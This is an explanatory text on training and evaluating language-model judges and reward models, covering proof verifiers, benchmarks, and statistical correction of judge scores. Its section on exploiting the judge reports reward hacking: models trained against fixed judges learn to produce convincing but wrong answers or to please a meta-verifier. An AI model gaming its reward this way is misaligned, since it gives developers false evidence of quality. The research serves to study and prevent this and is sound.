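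1. Several models write proofs of each problem and revise some of them. An existing judge checks each proof repeatedly, and the team selects proofs on which its verdicts vary.
2. Experts annotate the selected proofs. Together with the benchmark's existing labels, this gives about 2,000 annotations.
3. The models that wrote the flawed proofs repair them using the experts' suggested corrections. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 check the repairs, and about 1,200 proofs that pass become extra examples of valid proofs.
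4. The judge, which starts as a model with 35 billion parameters, learns by reinforcement. It writes an analysis and a verdict, and a second model compares both with the expert's annotation and awards one of four grades as the reward.
5. The finished judge checks each new proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight checks do.

Kong's team measured what each part added, using 94 proofs that they had kept out of the training data.

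| Judge | Valid proofs accepted (TPR) | Flawed proofs rejected (TNR) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Rewarded for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With extra expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| With eight checks | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the judge for good reasons helped it reject more flawed proofs without accepting fewer valid ones. The extra annotations made it too strict, because most of the selected proofs were flawed and it could earn plenty of reward by rejecting nearly everything. Adding the repaired proofs raised the share of valid proofs it accepted by almost 25 percentage points and lowered the share of flawed proofs it rejected by less than three.

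The final judge did better on both measures than GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, which accepted 63.2% of the valid proofs and rejected 80.0% of the flawed ones. But with only 94 proofs, a difference of eight points in either rate is at most seven proofs. No expert checked the repaired proofs, so the judge may have learned to accept errors that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 both missed.

### Checking the reasons on new proofs

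Kong's second model needs an expert's annotation of the proof to compare against. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted to check the reasons a judge gave when no expert had seen the proof.

Experts scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had fatal flaws. The judge was first trained to predict these scores, with a reward of 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|. It could therefore invent an error in a flawed proof and still earn the full reward by predicting the right score.

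To discourage the judge from inventing errors, Shao's team had experts grade its analyses and used the grades to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so the judge loses its reward when the meta-verifier detects an invented error. The average grade of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate. Because the meta-verifier assigned these grades, part of the increase could come from the judge learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly, even if they are no more accurate.

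The same method taught a proof-writing model to assess its own work. The model writes a proof and then an analysis of it, and its reward is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (grade of its analysis)

A model that writes a worthless proof, scores it 0 and explains the flaws well earns 0.24. If it claims that the same proof is perfect, it earns nothing. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

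As the proof-writer improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling of new proofs. The judge writes many analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier checks any errors they report. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported errors, the proof gets a 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao's team reports that the automated labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

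The process can still label a flawed proof as perfect if the judge misses the error every time, and training on that label teaches the judge to accept the error. Developers should therefore have experts check a random sample of the proofs labelled 1.

Experts found that the finished system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These results are good evidence that the judge was useful for training, but they don't measure how many flawed proofs the judge accepts.

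### Why eight checks are not eight opinions

Requiring all eight checks to accept a proof would be extremely strict if the checks were independent. On the benchmark's full set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and 26.7% of the flawed ones. Eight independent checks with these rates would all accept a valid proof with probability 0.789⁸, or 15%, and a flawed proof with probability 0.267⁸, or about 1 in 39,000.

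Kong's trained judge accepted 81.4% of valid proofs in a single check. If its checks were independent, a rule requiring all eight checks to accept would pass only 19% of valid proofs, but the rule passed 79.4%. It also passed 15% of flawed proofs, compared with 23% for a single check.

Checks by the same model aren't independent, because they share the same knowledge and blind spots and differ only in the random choices made while writing each analysis. Suppose the judge always accepts 15% of flawed proofs, because it cannot detect their flaws, and accepts each of the others 9.4% of the time. A single check would then accept 23% of flawed proofs, and eight checks would all accept 15%, which matches the measured rates. In this simplified case, two checks would already lower the rate to about 16%, and even a hundred would not lower it below 15%.

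Taking a majority vote is even less useful for finding errors. If only one check in five finds a flaw, the majority will accept the proof. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 flawed proofs, and it accepted seven. Using the majority of five verdicts didn't fix the problem.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, directed each check to a different part of the proof. The judge first reads the whole proof, then concentrates on each half and then on each quarter. If any check finds an error, the judge rejects the proof and skips the remaining rounds. On 300 olympiad-level solutions, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 86%.

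Some of that fall may be due to errors in the labels. Huang's team reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a proof that the dataset marked as correct. GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine cases and a minor one in another nine, and its objection was nonsense in the other two. For a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. Strictness therefore suits judges whose objections are usually right.

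### When the model learns to exploit the judge

Training against a fixed judge can lead to overoptimization, in which the judge's scores keep rising while the real quality of outputs falls. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour answers containing apologies. The model trained against it kept apologising, because apologies were rewarded, until training collapsed.

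Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a large reward model took the place of raters, and smaller reward models learned from its preferences. The team then optimized a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to measure the true quality. They described how far the language model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions (the KL divergence). When the small reward model picked the best of n answers, the true reward followed

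R = d(α − βd)

and when the language model trained by reinforcement learning, it followed

R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial benefit and β how quickly overoptimization reduces it. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of about six answers gives d = 1 and a true reward of 0.75. The reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, or about 150 answers. With more answers than that, the selected answer gets worse, even though the small reward model scores it higher. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. Penalizing the model for moving too far from the original, a common safeguard, had the same effect as stopping the training early.

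Recent judges have the same problem. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on primary-school maths, using judges that decided whether an answer was correct without seeing the reference answer. Wang also trained the model with gold labels as the reward. The table shows the results on 200 new problems after 150 training steps.

| Source of the reward | Answers accepted by the judge | Answers that were correct |
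|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Judge with 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Judge with 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Gold labels | – | 61% → 65% |

On a larger set of 500 problems, training with gold labels raised accuracy by 5.4 points, so the model was capable of improving. When trained against a judge, it learned to be convincing instead. The largest judge accepted 22% of wrong answers at the start of training and 54% by the end. In one answer it accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. These were small models, and an even smaller one didn't clearly improve with gold labels either.

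A more accurate judge isn't always better for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of creative writing that reasoned before their verdict with judges that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, models trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating. The rating of one model trained with a reasoning judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a model trained with an untrained version of the same judge.

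Reasoning may not have caused the difference, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. The ratings also came from a reference model that gave verdicts without reasoning, which may have favoured judges that did the same. A limited follow-up with another reference model was inconclusive. Still, developers should compare judges by the quality of the models trained with them, measured against gold labels not used in training, and stop training when that quality stops rising.

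Researchers can also update the judge as the model changes. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a judge learned to distinguish a model's answers from human-written ones. The trained model's answers beat a standard chat model's 58.1% of the time when the judge stayed fixed, and 85.8% of the time when researchers kept retraining the judge on the model's latest answers. For rubric-based judges, experts can revise the criteria instead. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a system for driving that does this whenever the model stops improving, with experts settling disagreements. The judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85.

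Rubric writers can also look for loopholes in advance. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) refined rubrics by comparing several excellent and varied answers, which delayed overoptimization in health and finance tasks. Very good answers show where a rubric gives full marks too easily, and a model starts producing answers of that quality late in training. *PIRA* (2025) lists other defences, including combining several reward models, which works best if the models have different weaknesses.

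### When a stronger model arrives

A judge can also become outdated without anyone training a model against it. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with maths problems that had known answers. The responses came from four mostly older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and five mostly newer ones, which solved 42–50%. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect response from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. The team trained three judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters, each in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and both together.

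All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Outdated training data could explain the drop, but a stronger model's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on the same test, which is better evidence that the older data was out of date. The newer data improved judges trained with supervised fine-tuning by no more than about two points, and those trained with DPO by at least four.

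These losses are much smaller than the fall in true negative rate that Gupta and Joshi cite for another judge. The difference may come from the task. Singh's judges could rely on exactly one of the two answers being correct, so they only had to compare them. A judge given a single wrong answer can accept it without detecting the error.

A judge can be updated without training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues continued training the three judges that had been trained by DPO on answers from older, weaker models, this time using answers from newer, stronger models. Two of them then did about as well on the newer answers as a judge trained from scratch, and the third closed about half the gap between the original judge and a new one. Judges trained only on newer answers also remained usable on older ones, scoring between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than the original judges.

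New questions were often a bigger problem than new models. Judges usually scored 2 to 10 points lower on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions. A developer who holds back some answers for testing but trains on other answers to the same questions will overestimate how well the judge handles new questions. The test set therefore needs questions the judge has never seen, with answers from the models it will have to check.

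## Testing a judge against a benchmark

Before relying on a judge, developers can run it on a benchmark of outputs that already have gold labels and count how often its verdicts match the labels. The meaning of the score depends on the labels, which record the answer people preferred in some benchmarks and the correct answer in others.

### Preferred answers and correct answers

Suppose most raters of the password question prefer answer A, which wrongly says that SHA-256 is fine. A judge that also picks A is marked right on a preference benchmark but wrong on a correctness benchmark. The two kinds of benchmark mostly agree on easy questions, where people can see which answer is right. On harder questions, people may rely on length, tone and how plausible an answer sounds, and a judge can match their choices by doing the same.

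*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on both kinds of benchmark. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, came close to the much larger Kimi K2.5 at matching human preferences (0.81 against 0.85), but was far worse at recognising correct answers (0.65 against 0.86).

Some judges are better at picking correct answers than at matching people's preferences. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Kimi-K3 picked the correct answer in 93.5% of pairs from a correctness benchmark but matched people's choices only about 60% of the time on Arena-Expert, a preference benchmark. The lower figure isn't necessarily a fault in the judge, because people's preferences differ too. Cao's team also had judges compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as how specific or insightful each answer was. For one question about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to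 11 over which answer was better, and they mainly disagreed about whether specificity or insight mattered more. All 19 found the same answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other answer more insightful.

Judges disagree about correctness as well as taste. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 91.5% of comparisons of harmfulness, but on only 66.0% of comparisons of final-answer correctness. Cao and colleagues raised judges' average agreement with a given set of labels from 66.5% to 72.0% by changing how much each attribute counted. But reweighting can't supply knowledge that a judge lacks, such as why a fast hash function is bad for passwords.

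Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass these checks. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" therefore ranks above "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. This order seems sensible for most factual tasks, and it means that a preference score is weak evidence that a judge can be trusted to check facts.

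### JudgeBench: one right answer and one wrong one

Tan's team built JudgeBench from hard questions with known answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on programming. Since one model wrote both responses, a judge can't do well just by recognising the style of a better model.

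Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so each judge evaluates every pair twice, with the order swapped. It gets credit only if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero, and one that picks at random each time scores 25%. A judge that picks at random but keeps the same choice in both orders scores 50%. A score below 50% may therefore come from inconsistency as well as an inability to identify the correct answer.

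GPT-4o scored 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first. The best model that Tan and colleagues tested, o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, scored 80.9%. By September 2026, Cao and colleagues had measured 90.9% for Qwen3.6-27B and 93.5% for Kimi-K3. Their figures cover only the quarter of the pairs they held out for testing, so the comparison is rough, but JudgeBench is clearly no longer difficult for the best judges. Errors in the source datasets' answer keys could account for a fair share of the judges' remaining mistakes.

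A judge's score also depends on which model wrote the responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs of GPT-4o's responses but 44.8% on pairs of its own. Claude's pairs were also slightly harder for GPT-4o, which scored 53.9% on them, so not all of the drop comes from Claude judging itself. But a model that gets a question wrong on some attempts is likely to have trouble spotting the same mistake as a judge.

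Tan's team also had the models solve the problems directly, and found that judging was hardly easier than solving. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% on both tasks. Results differed widely between subjects. Claude solved 88% of the programming problems but picked the right program only 64% of the time, whereas GPT-4o was better at judging maths solutions than at solving the problems itself (75% against 59%).

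### RewardBench 2: predicting whether a reward model will be useful

A developer choosing a reward model mostly wants to know whether it will lead to better outputs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* with this in mind. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased messages that people sent to chatbots and agreed to share. Earlier benchmarks often reused prompts from tests of finished models, so a reward model could appear to predict performance on those tests because it had seen the same questions.

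In every group except Ties, a reward model scores four answers to each prompt and must score the only good answer highest.

| Group | Prompts | Where correct and incorrect answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Models answer normally or with instructions to include subtle errors, and two other models must agree on the label |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
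| Maths | 183 | The models' most common answer serves as a provisional key, and a person checks every item |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies criteria for when to help and when to refuse, and people check every item |
| Focus | 495 | A model alters the prompt slightly, and answers to the altered prompt count as incorrect |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers write questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow" |

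In the Ties group, every right answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that scores "red" much higher than "green" when both are right would train a model to give the same answer every time.

The labels in the Factuality group are the least reliable because two models can agree on a false statement and the researchers only spot-checked the results.

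Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Some of this drop probably comes from comparing the good answer with three bad ones instead of one. If a reward model prefers the good answer to a single bad one 90% of the time, and the comparisons are independent, it prefers the good answer to all three bad ones only 73% of the time (0.9³). The best reward model in the original results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. Land and Bikel's audit suggested that Skywork may have tuned this model towards such benchmarks, which could explain some of its lead.

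Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it performs in best-of-N selection. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models chose one answer per question. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of their choices, which is strong enough to make the benchmark a useful first filter.

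The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik's team trained the same model with 17 different reward models, using PPO, a common algorithm, and averaged the results over nine tests. Very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results. But reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% produced models that did about equally well, so above a modest level a higher score made almost no difference.

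Benchmark scores did not predict training results at all when the reward model came from a different family than the model in training. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, built on Llama's instruction-following version, often gave little or no improvement to a model from the Tulu family. Reward models whose training prompts differed from those used in the reinforcement learning also did worse. Scores on other benchmarks did not predict these failures either. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own base model, rather than download the reward model itself. These results fit Raychev's experiments with creative writing, in which training with the more accurate judges usually produced worse models.

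In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) object that such studies measure usefulness indirectly, through standard tests that don't capture what users want from open-ended answers. They built pairs of answers that were both good in general but differed in whether they met one user's stated wishes. No judge picked the right answer more than 76% of the time. But the test withheld the user's profile from the judges, so they had to guess what the user wanted. The score therefore suggests that general training can't replace information about the user. It is weaker evidence that judges are bad at using that information.

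### Hard2Verify: checking every step

A judge of long proofs can't assume that one of two answers is right. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent maths olympiads. Annotators, most with advanced degrees, labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, and each label went through three rounds of review. The work took over 500 hours, or about two and a half per solution. A step counted as incorrect if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without proper justification. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

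The main measure is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate:

balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

Balanced F1 is close to zero whenever the true positive rate (TPR) or the true negative rate (TNR) is. A judge that accepts everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%, so its balanced F1 is 0, although the simple average of the two rates is 50%. FindTheFlaws uses a different F1, on which the same judge scores 0.67 when half the solutions are correct.

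Pandit's team tested 29 judges on three tasks: labeling every step, accepting or rejecting the whole solution, and finding the first step with an error. The table shows balanced F1 for six of the judges.

| Judge | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
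| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |

Whole-solution scores are the highest because a judge gets credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if it objects to the wrong step. The process reward model in the table, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 at finding first errors on ProcessBench, whose solutions came from weaker models, but less than half that on Hard2Verify.

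Weak judges failed by accepting almost everything. On single steps, GPT-4.1 had a balanced F1 of 24.7 and an average of TPR and TNR of 56.2%. Together, these figures imply a TPR of about 98% and a TNR of about 14%, so it missed roughly six of every seven flawed steps. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The annotators caught this error, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B marked the step correct without mentioning it.

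Judges improved more with extra reasoning than with extra votes. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on single steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking the majority of up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

Pandit and colleagues also conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, because models usually labelled a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a judge can match the solving rate, the share of steps written correctly, without any skill by marking every step correct. Only the margin above that rate counts as evidence, and for a lenient judge like Claude Sonnet 4 it shows little about whether the judge can find errors. On Tan's pairs, which give a cleaner comparison, checking was about as hard as solving.

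### VerifierBench: lenient and strict judges

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues published more recent results for VerifierBench, their set of 888 proofs in which experts separated fatal errors from recoverable ones. The last column shows balanced F1 when another model also checks the judge's reasons against the expert's.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted (TPR) | Flawed proofs rejected (TNR) | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, with reasons |
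|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 almost never rejected a valid proof, but it accepted 62% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh (GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting) caught nearly twice as many flawed proofs but rejected about a fifth of the valid ones. Kong's team attributed 94 of its 95 rejections of valid proofs to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error.

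Of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted, 88% had faults in the reasoning or structure, such as an unjustified leap or an incomplete argument. Every judge scored lower when Kong's team checked its reasons.

Models that were better at writing proofs were not much better judges overall. On 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both the proving and the judging tests, the correlation between proving ability and balanced F1 was only 0.21 across the eleven models. Proving ability correlated much more strongly with the share of flawed proofs a model rejected (0.78), but some of the stronger provers were also too strict. GPT-5.5-xhigh, for example, accepted only 53% of the valid proofs in this subset.

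These VerifierBench scores don't cover GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Kimi-K3 or Anthropic's Fable models, and the Hard2Verify scores include no model newer than GPT-5. Newer models are much better at proving theorems, so they will probably reject more flawed proofs, but it is harder to guess whether they will also reject fewer valid ones. Kimi-K3's 93.5% on JudgeBench doesn't settle this, because choosing between a right and a wrong answer is easier than deciding whether a single proof is sound.

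### How often an acceptance is right

Most people who use a judge want to know the chance that an output is correct, given that the judge accepted it. This depends on the judge's two rates and on the share of outputs that are valid in the first place, written here as π:

P(valid, given accepted) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and 300 are valid. This share is realistic, since GLM-5.2 proved 29% of the doctoral-level problems it tried, as judged by Kong's automatic verifier. At its VerifierBench rates, GPT-5.5-xhigh would accept about 237 valid proofs and 187 flawed ones, so 56% of the proofs it accepted would be valid. Claude Opus 4.8 would accept 289 valid proofs and 435 flawed ones, so only 40% of the proofs it accepted would be valid.

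| Share of proofs that are valid | GPT-5.5-xhigh: acceptance right | Opus 4.8: acceptance right | GPT-5.5-xhigh: rejection right | Opus 4.8: rejection right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15% | 97% | 99% |
| 30% | 56% | 40% | 89% | 96% |
| 50% | 75% | 61% | 78% | 91% |
| 80% | 92% | 86% | 46% | 72% |

A lenient judge's rejections are stronger evidence than its acceptances. If Opus 4.8 rejects a proof, there is a good chance the proof is flawed, even when most proofs are valid. A developer could use Opus 4.8 to discard some proofs cheaply and send the rest to a stricter judge or an expert.

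A judge's acceptances are very reliable only if its false positive rate is very low. If 30% of proofs are valid and the judge has a TPR of 79%, it must accept fewer than 2% of flawed proofs for its acceptances to be right 95% of the time. Kong's own trained judge, which runs eight checks, accepted 15% of flawed proofs in its test, so its acceptances would be right about 69% of the time. These calculations also assume that the rates stay the same on new proofs, but a stronger model's errors may be harder to catch.

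The same arithmetic can badly inflate a model's reported score. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) examines questions about perovskite solar cells, on which the tested model's true accuracy was 20.4%. Without the answer key, Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of the wrong answers and put the model's accuracy at 62%. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the answers it accepted were correct. Claude Opus, by contrast, rejected 31% of the correct answers because it couldn't work out the underlying statistics on its own.

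### An automated grader and three physicians

Judges can do much better when experts have written down what to look for. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had physicians write specific criteria for answers to clinical questions and link each medical claim to a passage in a guideline or other source. Their automated grader, built on gpt-oss-120B, checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

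To test the grader, Zhao's team had three senior physicians who had not written the criteria independently make the same 1,296 decisions about a model's answers to 159 cases based on real laboratory reports. The team compared the grader with the physicians' majority vote. They also compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician broke the tie when those two disagreed. The main measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the rarer verdict counts equally.

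| | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grader | 0.930 | 94.5% | 0.86 |
| Single physician, average | 0.904 | 92.3% | 0.81 |

The grader agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. Both did worst on criteria about applying evidence to the particular patient, where the grader's kappa was 0.70 and the physicians' ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. The physicians' disagreement makes the gold labels for these criteria less certain, so the grader's small lead doesn't show that it has better clinical judgement.

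Zhao and colleagues describe the grader as an approximation for use with their criteria, not a replacement for physicians. They tested it on only one of the two kinds of open-ended case in their benchmark, and all the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also warn that a grader that agrees with physicians can still share biases with the models it grades.

The written criteria probably account for much of the grader's success. Without such a list, gpt-oss-120B accepted 61% of the flawed proofs on VerifierBench. Checking whether an answer mentions a particular threshold is a much narrower task than finding an error nobody has described. If the physicians' criteria left out a danger, the grader would miss it too and could still agree perfectly with the physicians.

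### A checklist for reading a judge's score

- Find out what the gold labels record and who made them. If models supplied the labels, a judge may score well by sharing their mistakes.
- Look for the TPR and TNR separately. If a benchmark gives only their average and the balanced F1, the two rates can be recovered from those figures, although one still needs to know which is which.
- Compare the score with what a judge could get without reading anything. Guessing scores 25% when there are four answers and one is right, and accepting everything can give high accuracy when most outputs are correct.
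- Check whether the judge saw one output or two, and whether it had the answer key. On hard tasks in which a model calls software tools, *AgentJudgeBench* found that judges without the correct result levelled off at 77–82% accuracy, whatever their size.
- See which models wrote the outputs. Errors from a model two generations old are usually easier to catch than those of the model a developer wants to check.
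- Look for a score that includes the judge's reasons, especially if the judge will also give feedback or help an expert find errors.
- Ask whether irrelevant changes alter the verdict. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2026), all 26 judges of computer code were sensitive to changes such as the order of the answers, the names of variables or misleading comments.
- Consider whether the judge may have trained on the test. Tan and colleagues suspected this when reward models reached 97% on the reasoning part of the first RewardBench, which includes data from the widely used PRM800K.
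- Check the number of items. With 350 pairs, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so a two-point lead means little.
- Be careful about carrying a score over to another use. A survey by You, Cai and colleagues (2026), *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, lists two small judges that scored 82.9% and 82.2% on RewardBench but 44.8% and 67.0% on JudgeBench.
- Work out how often an acceptance would be right at the share of valid outputs expected in use. If that share is unknown, experts can estimate it by labelling a random sample of the outputs, and the same labels will show whether the judge's published rates still hold.

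## Correcting for a judge's own mistakes

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a useful score for a model. If developers know how often the judge accepts correct outputs and how often it accepts flawed ones, they can use the share it accepts to estimate the share that is correct. Alternatively, experts can label a small random sample, and developers can adjust the judge's score by the average difference between the experts' labels and the judge's verdicts on that sample. Both methods correct only the average score, so they don't show which verdicts were wrong.

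### Working backwards from the error rates

If a share π of the outputs is correct, the judge accepts a share

q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

and solving for π gives

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose GPT-5.5-xhigh checks 10,000 proofs and accepts 42.4% of them. If its VerifierBench rates hold for these proofs (a true positive rate of 78.9% and a false positive rate of 26.7%), the share of valid proofs is (0.424 − 0.267) / (0.789 − 0.267), or 0.30.

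Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978, and use it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that the uncorrected score is too high when the true share is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), and too low when it is above. For GPT-5.5-xhigh, this threshold is 56%. A model whose proofs are valid 30% of the time would get an uncorrected score of 42%, and one whose proofs are valid 80% of the time would get 68%, so the gap between them would shrink from 50 points to 26.

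*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to a judge that looked for similar items in different peer reviews. The judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. It would flag about 3.2% of pairs even if none were similar, so the researchers set the corrected figure to zero whenever the judge flagged a smaller share. They applied the same two rates to all 65,704 pairs, which they list as a limitation.

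The correction also magnifies uncertainty. If experts label m₁ correct outputs and m₀ flawed ones to measure the judge's rates, and the judge then checks n new outputs, the variance of the estimate is about

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + π² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

A large n removes only the first term. Suppose experts label 200 random proofs and find 60 valid and 140 flawed, and the judge then checks 10,000 more. The resulting estimate that 30% of proofs are valid has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Using the experts' labels alone would give a more precise estimate, with a margin of about 6 points.

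Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction works better than counting the experts' labels. A judge that is equally good at recognising correct and flawed outputs must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to help at all. If it is right 90% of the time, the correction helps when the model's true score is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

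### Rates measured on something else

The formula gives a wrong estimate if the judge's rates on the new outputs differ from the measured ones. Suppose developers had measured those rates on proofs with more obvious errors, and the judge had accepted only 10% of the flawed ones. They would then estimate that (0.424 − 0.10) / (0.789 − 0.10), or 47%, of the new proofs were valid, when the true share is 30%.

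Comparing two models is especially risky. A new model's proofs might also be valid 30% of the time, but with errors that are harder to spot, so that the judge accepts 40% of its flawed proofs. The judge would then accept 51.7% of its proofs overall, 9 points more than for the old model. Correcting this figure with the judge's error rates on the old model gives an estimate of 48% valid. The correction doubles the apparent gain to 18 points, although the true share of valid proofs has not changed.

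*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case that was even worse. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same rates for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points.

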